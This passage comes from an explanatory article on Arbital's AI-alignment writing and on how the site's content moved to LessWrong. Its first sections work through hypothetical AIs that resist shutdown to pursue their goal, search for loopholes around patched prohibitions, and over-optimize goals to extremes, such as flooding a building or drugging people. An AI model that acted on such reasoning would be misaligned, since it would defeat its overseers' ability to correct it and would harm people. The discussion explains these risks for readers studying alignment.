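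As an example with invented numbers, suppose an AI thinks people want either A or B, with equal probability. If it guesses, it scores 100 or 0, an average of 50. If it lets people shut it down and continue without it, they will score 70 in either case. Of these two options, deferring is better. But the AI can also stay on, watch people until it knows which goal is right, and then pursue that goal better than they could, scoring nearly 100. A capable AI will notice this option before it has learned anything, so it has a reason to resist shutdown from the start.

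This would be harmless if the AI were certain to learn the right goal. The danger is that the rule telling it what to learn could be wrong. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, programmers define human values by reference to human brains. While the AI knows little about brains, it treats a shout of "stop!" as useful evidence. Later it scans a brain, concludes that what brains want most is heroin, and learns nothing more from the shouting. Making the AI's uncertainty permanent doesn't help, because if nothing can resolve that uncertainty, people's objections aren't evidence about it.

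Christiano agreed with a good deal of this. In a 2017 essay also called *Corrigibility*, he wrote that if an AI accepts correction only because it shares its overseer's long-term values, a slight difference in those values could make them adversaries. He proposed an AI that acts on the overseer's short-term preferences, which include wanting to be able to correct it. When the overseer pressed the button, the AI would turn off because the overseer wanted it to. Christiano thought the AI would not need an accurate model of human values to predict that people don't want it to lie to them. A roughly corrigible AI would also want its successors to match the overseer's preferences better, so small errors would tend to shrink. He called this a "broad basin of attraction", and it was an important part of his optimism about alignment.

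Yudkowsky thought that only a human would find such predictions easy. He also argued, as Christiano summarized it, that nobody should rely on corrigibility unless it is simple enough to formalize and check, because an AI that seemed corrigible when weaker might interpret the same principle in some extreme way once it was more intelligent. Christiano expected corrigibility to shape how the AI reasoned, not to be an explicit principle that the AI would reconsider. He thought that predicting the overseer would get easier as AI improved, which seems right. But a paperclip maximizer could also predict that people would object to it, so the proposal depends on training that reliably produces an agent that acts on those predictions. Christiano granted that learned corrigibility would be no protection if the learning was unreliable.

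Max Harms, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, has since proposed making deference an AI's only goal. In a podcast interview with Robert Wiblin, Harms argued for an AI with no views of its own about how the world should be, because even values people agree with would become distorted as the AI improved itself. Wiblin said in his introduction that no AI company was working on this.

### Why patches fail

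Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* explains why programmers who forbid the bad consequences of an AI's goal one by one may never finish. In its example, an AI told to make people happy behaves well until it becomes clever enough to think of giving them heroin. The programmers penalize that, and it turns to cocaine. They penalize the known drugs, and it starts planning research into a new one. They forbid it to drug anyone by force, and it plans to pay humans to do so. Whatever made the first plan score highly usually makes some similar plan score highly too. The AI eventually behaves well again, but by the time it thinks of altering brains directly, it is too capable for anyone to edit.

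Yudkowsky expected this problem only when an AI searches for ways to reach a goal, in a setting too complex for anyone to list them all, and nobody can specify exactly what people value. In noughts and crosses, a programmer can forbid the centre square and check that no other square is nearly the same. A chess program doesn't need endless patches because its programmers can say exactly what counts as winning.

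*Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* considers whether an AI, given enough example patches, could infer the ones nobody had written, without simply learning to manipulate people. A commenter gave a real example of the nearest unblocked strategy problem, Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko, which devised strategies for a naval wargame and found similar ones after the rules changed.

Christiano commented under Arbital's page that he agreed with its basic view, but that a design of this kind looked "totally doomed" anyway, so reasonable researchers wouldn't build one. Yudkowsky suggested that their real disagreement was about whether powerful AIs would maximize anything over a rich range of options. He bet that even Christiano's designs would do so somewhere, once somebody worked out the details. Much of Arbital's alignment writing depends on this question, because its arguments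 about patches are far weaker if AIs don't maximize in this way.

Arbital's *Edge instantiation* explains why the best-scoring plan is so often a strange one. Bill Hibbard, an early writer on the subject, had suggested training AIs to make humans smile. Yudkowsky replied that filling space with tiny molecular smiley faces would produce the most smiles. Maximizing the number of faces drives their size down, since the goal doesn't mention size. The page credits Russell with the general point that maximizing some features of a solution pushes the others to extremes. It describes edge instantiation as a special case of what Bostrom had called perverse instantiation.

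Giving the AI a goal that it can complete does not help much either. Suppose an agent scores 1 if a cauldron holds at least four buckets of water and 0 otherwise. After pouring in four buckets, it might be 99.9% sure of success. It could reach 99.99% by building copies of itself to keep refilling the cauldron, so it does, and floods the building. If the agent instead accepts any plan with an expected score of at least 0.999, flooding the building is still one of those plans, and the agent may choose it if any step in its reasoning happens to favour it.

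### The Optimizer's Curse and Goodhart's Curse

Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* gives a statistical reason to expect this kind of trouble. Yudkowsky coined the name for a combination of two older ideas, Goodhart's Law and the Optimizer's Curse. Goodhart's Law is usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The Optimizer's Curse is that an agent has probably overestimated the option it rates highest, even if each estimate is unbiased.

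Suppose an agent chooses among 1,000 options whose true values follow a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each of the agent's estimates is the true value plus an independent error from the same distribution, so the estimates have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution is about 3.24 on average, so the best-looking option has an estimate of about $3.24 \times 1.41 \approx 4.6$. Values and errors vary equally, so on average half of that estimate is error, and the option is really worth about 2.3. With a million options, the estimate rises to about 6.9 and the true value to about 3.4, so the agent overestimates its choice by more when it has more options.

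The agent has still done much better than the 0 it would expect from choosing at random. A commenter on *Goodhart's Curse and Limitations on AI Alignment* raised this objection, saying that the Optimizer's Curse leaves optimizers disappointed but better off. Yudkowsky's page includes a similar counterexample from the researcher Scott Garrabrant.

The objection fails when the errors are larger for the worse options. In another of the page's examples, five actions are worth \$10 each, and the agent's estimates of them have a standard deviation of \$2. Five others are worth −\$20 each, and the estimates of those have a standard deviation of \$100. The agent picks one of the bad five about nine times in ten, because their estimates vary so widely that one of them is usually the highest. On average it loses about \$17, whereas picking at random would lose \$5.

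An agent that knew how uncertain its estimates were could correct for this by halving them in the first example and avoiding the bad five in the second. Goodhart's Curse adds a mistake in the goal itself, which the agent has no reason to correct. If the formal goal people give the AI differs slightly from what they value, more evidence only makes the AI surer about the formal goal. A wider search then finds more options that score highly on the goal but that people would hate. The agent finds these without looking for mistakes, because unusually high scores tend to occur where the goal is wrong. How often this ends badly is less clear, and according to the page, nobody had yet convincingly set out the exact conditions.

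### Pivotal acts

These arguments led Yudkowsky to consider AIs that limit how hard they pursue a goal, which Arbital called mild optimization. Such an AI, asked to paint a car pink, would paint one car and stop. A related proposal was a low-impact AI, which avoids large side effects of any kind. Both were unsolved problems, but they looked easier than building an AI that shares everything people value.

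A limited AI might be too weak to matter, however, and the idea of a pivotal act sets a standard for how much it would need to do. LessWrong's 2025 selection, *Eliezer’s Lost Alignment Articles / The Arbital Sequence*, defines a pivotal act as one that would make a large positive difference to things a billion years in the future, such as a decisive win. On this view, people could give a limited AI one task of that size and put off the harder problem of giving it human values as a whole. LessWrong's team counted the pivotal act among Arbital's misunderstood ideas. The idea is also hard to reconcile with low impact, because an AI designed to avoid large effects would have to bring about one of the largest in history.

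## What happened to Arbital's text, software and people after it closed?

Most of what people wrote on Arbital is now on LessWrong, whose team imported it in February 2025. For seven years before that, it stayed on the original site, which got slower and gradually stopped working. Readers kept their own copies during that time.

### The handover to MIRI

Before the company closed, Andreev told LessWrong readers in *What's up with Arbital?* that the platform was almost certainly not going away, because Yudkowsky was still writing alignment pages there and relied heavily on its features. If the venture failed completely, he thought MIRI would probably adopt the platform for its own use. In the *Arbital postmortem* he confirmed that all the software and intellectual property would go to MIRI. A few people, including one of the investors, had asked him to make the code open source, and he thought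 that was likely. No public copy of the code is easy to find, so it is unclear whether it was released.

An open release might not have attracted many programmers anyway. Andreev said in 2017 that the technology was somewhat obsolete and that the code had accumulated a lot of unnecessary features. For Arbital 2.0 he picked a different programming language, interface framework, database and text editor, and called them "much much better choices all around". But he also said that if he wanted to write explanations, he would be hard pressed to find a better website than the original Arbital.

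The site stayed online but deteriorated. By 2019 at least one reader found it too slow to use. By 2024 its search had broken, and restrictions in Google's App Engine, which hosted the site, made the search very hard to fix. By early 2025 nobody could register or log in, and pages loaded slowly or not at all.

### The scrape and the mirrors

In 2019 a LessWrong user called emmab wrote a program to copy all of Arbital because the site was "unusably slow and hard to search". The program produced plain web pages that people could download and read without Arbital's software. Their only dynamic component was MathJax, a standard tool for displaying formulas.

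The first version had gaps. A reader noticed that it lacked Yudkowsky's dialogue on Solomonoff induction, a mathematical theory of ideal prediction, and that Arbital itself returned only an error for that page. A second version in June 2019 included the dialogue. Copies went up on the site obormot.net and on GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading LessWrong, and both still seemed to be available in 2026. The obormot.net copy includes Arbital's practice page, which invites readers to test a feature by editing the page, but readers can't edit the copy.

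Patrick Stevens, who had written many of Arbital's mathematics pages without pay, was among those who thanked emmab. About a year earlier, he had asked for a data dump and been told that it was too difficult. He had no easy way to get his own writing back in bulk until emmab, a stranger, scraped the site.

Another commenter took the scrape as evidence that Arbital's elaborate features never added more than about 30% to the value its text would have had on an ordinary site. The figure is a guess, and the scrape can't confirm it, because the people who were glad to have the text had no working Arbital to compare it with. But readers did want the text enough to do without nearly everything the company had built. The GreaterWrong mirror had no working claims and no controls for choosing between lenses (the alternative versions of a page), but a member of the LessWrong team still called it a really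 good resource for linking to.

### How the text came to LessWrong

Oliver Habryka worked briefly at Arbital in 2017 and went on to lead the new LessWrong. In 2024 he took part in an exchange about combining forums with wikis, which the pseudonymous essayist Gwern published as *Proposal*. Habryka wrote there that Arbital was "going through another round of slowly rotting away" and that he was thinking about importing all of it.

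Habryka wanted to do more than rescue Arbital's text. LessWrong posts are tied to the day they appear, and he wanted the site to have more writing like Gwern's essays, which Gwern keeps revising for years so that other people can cite them as stable references. The forum's wiki mostly described the tags on posts, and members could not create wiki pages that were not tags. He thought importing Arbital would be a natural occasion to change that.

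Robert Mushkatblat, a LessWrong developer who posts as RobertM, announced the import with three colleagues on 20 February 2025. The team had worked with MIRI to move Arbital's public content, and had redesigned LessWrong's own wiki pages a few weeks earlier to find the bugs first. According to *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*, they rebuilt these features for use on any wiki page:

- Lenses appear as tabs, and people can link straight to a particular one.
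- Readers can like a page or a lens, and everyone can see who did. Likes don't affect anybody's karma, but they decide the order of LessWrong's list of concepts.
- Authors can write one or more summaries to appear when a reader hovers over a link. Without one, the reader sees the page's first paragraph.
- A link to a page that nobody has written yet shows up in red, which on Arbital was a way of marking an idea that still needed explaining.
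- Claims let readers record a probability. LessWrong had once offered nearly the same thing through a research organisation called Ought, and had frozen the old predictions when Ought withdrew its service, so the team revived them.

Likes replaced an older system in which readers voted on individual edits. The team had hoped those votes would reward good contributions, but they hadn't worked well, and readers couldn't have used them to tell which pages were good anyway. The new list ranks each page by the score of its best-liked version, so a page that scores 30 but has a lens that scores 50 comes above a page that scores 40.

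The team imported paths and requisites, which Arbital used to give each reader a suitable route, only in what it called "limited read-only formats". It did the same with the labels for a page's speed and its relationships to other pages. These features remain on old pages to keep the structure intact, but nobody can use them for new ones. Requisites had needed constant adjustment by hand on Arbital, which is probably why a team with a forum to run did not revive them.

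*More about Arbital* (2016), by Andreev and Yudkowsky, is an example of an imported page. It has a main tab and five lenses, which cover Arbital as a wiki and as a place for explanations, blogging, information and discussion. It also lists its parent and child pages. The page also appears on the Alignment Forum, LessWrong's sister site for researchers.

In 2016, Andreev and Bruylant had offered to have Arbital replace LessWrong. Since the import, the page on which they made that offer has been part of LessWrong's wiki.

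### Whose edits should a wiki accept?

When a reader asked what lenses were for, a commenter replied under the announcement that they address the central problem of any wiki. An expert often looks at a Wikipedia page and thinks they could write a much better one, but doesn't bother, because it would take a lot of effort and the person who wrote the existing page is attached to it and will probably argue for undoing the change. With lenses, the expert can add a new version beside the old one without destroying anybody's work, and if readers like it more, it can become the main version. The commenter added that wikis tend to read as if a committee had written them, and that lenses leave room for an individual voice.

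Arbital had meant lenses mainly for different audiences. On LessWrong, competition between authors became the main argument for having them.

Readers of the announcement were confused about what a lens was. One thought it was a subject as seen by one opinionated person. Another disagreed and said lenses were versions for different people, such as programmers or the general public. A third pointed out that the second had used the word "version" without noticing, and suggested it as a better name. Someone else had expected software to generate each lens as a different view of the same material, and was disoriented to find that a lens was a separate piece of writing.

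Gwern had raised a more serious doubt in the exchange with Habryka. People tired of Wikipedia's demand for consensus keep starting wikis where everyone can have their own version of an entry, and these usually end up deserted. Gwern knew of none that had really succeeded, and listed Arbital among the failures. Gwern argued that active editors are so few that splitting them between parallel versions leaves each version neglected. The wikis that last have one agreed version of each page and a small, devoted group who do most of the editing.

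Gwern still thought a mixture was worth trying, and suggested a shared entry that anyone could edit, with personal entries by named users underneath it. Only the owner could change a personal entry, but other people could copy it into the shared one if its ideas caught on. Habryka worried about how to decide which pages should exist. He thought video game wikis do well because the game's programmers have already divided its world into levels and enemies, and editors can use the same divisions. He thought shared wikis decay when their subject can be divided in many ways. Gwern answered that a personal entry didn't need a shared one above it, so people could divide a subject however they liked.

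The import avoids some of these problems because the alignment pages were already written and divided up, mostly by Yudkowsky, but it doesn't supply editors. The person who defended lenses conceded that deciding whose edits to accept becomes the central problem only once somebody cares about the wiki. Early readers also found that LessWrong was not yet well set up for editors. One asked for a prominent list of recent changes, so that editors could notice and encourage one another, and found that only administrators could put pages into categories. Another wanted to dispute a step in one of Yudkowsky's arguments, but the comment button opened a box that hid the article and asked for proposed changes to the page.

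The team also warned that they would judge edits to the best imported pages by a substantially higher standard, especially pages in a single author's voice. This protects the writing people came to read, but a newcomer who wants to improve one of Yudkowsky's pages will often have to write a lens instead, and it is unclear how many people have done so.

### The curated sequence

Because a wiki has no set starting point, LessWrong's Ruben Bloom and Mushkatblat published a reading list on the same day, *Eliezer’s Lost Alignment Articles / The Arbital Sequence*. The team first chose about twenty pages they found most engaging and valuable. They paid some test readers to review the choices, then settled the order using those readers' comments and their own taste. They described the order as a list of top hits, with the restriction that anyone starting at the top should not miss any major prerequisite.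 Arbital's path algorithm was meant to ensure the same thing for each reader separately, while the team made a single list by hand for all readers.

The list has 38 entries in two equal tiers. The first tier is for pages that are a good read. It opens with pages on the frame of mind needed to build a safe AI, the subgoals that almost any agent would find useful, and the danger that an AI that behaves well in training may stop doing so afterwards. Yudkowsky called this last problem a context disaster, and the team added that people now call it misgeneralization. The first tier also includes the Bayes' rule guide and an introduction to economics for AI researchers worried about unemployment. The team thought the second tier was just as good but harder or of narrower interest. It starts with mathematics (uncountable infinities, the axiom of choice, category theory) and includes the Solomonoff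 dialogue that the first scrape had missed. The last entry is Yudkowsky's explanation of Arbital itself.

The team noted that neither Yudkowsky nor MIRI had endorsed the selection or the order. The selection therefore reflects what LessWrong's staff and a few paid readers found worthwhile in 2025, not necessarily which pages Yudkowsky considers most important or still agrees with. The page on the properties of advanced agents mistakenly appears in both tiers, with a different description in each.

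Readers found other errors after the import. The link to the page on pivotal acts was broken, and the team fixed it. In the e-mailed version, every link in the list failed. The category theory page had odd wording around the term "terminal object", apparently because the import dropped a plural from the original link. These faults are small, but a strange phrase on an imported page may come from the import rather than the author, and comparing the page with one of the mirrors can show which.

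### The site since the import

The team promised to redirect arbital.com links to the matching LessWrong pages once Yudkowsky had approved the result. They hoped to do it within a few weeks but set no deadline, because he might ask for substantial changes first. Whether the redirect ever went live is unclear.

There is little evidence of new editing either. Both *More about Arbital* and the offer to replace LessWrong still had their 2016 dates after the import, but nobody has much reason to update pages about a defunct company. The reading list on LessWrong's wiki still had 38 entries in 2026, including the repeated page.

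### The people

Andreev did not say in the postmortem what Rogstad, Zolayvar or Bruylant did next. He was still in touch with LessWrong in July 2020, when a notice there listed him as a speaker at a Sunday event, along with Scott Garrabrant and Stuart Armstrong.

Andreev had also explained that he was not going back to Arbital 2.0 because he was burnt out and no longer thought it would obviously help with AI safety. By 2018 he also thought people would take a site purely about AI safety seriously, which the founders had doubted. If he ever returned to this kind of work, he would build an explanation site for Yudkowsky and others who wanted to write about AI safety, though he suspected the real shortage was of good writing and people who read it.

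Other people have since built something similar. AI Safety Info, which the AI safety communicator Rob Miles started, answers questions about existential risk from AI for audiences from beginners to future researchers. When its makers announced it in *Stampy's AI Safety Info soft launch*, it had 280 answers online and hundreds more in draft. They had paid a small team of editors for three months to improve and expand the material. Andreev had considered paying Arbital's authors and decided that it wouldn't scale, but an answer to a single question is probably much quicker to write than a chapter in a mathematics course.
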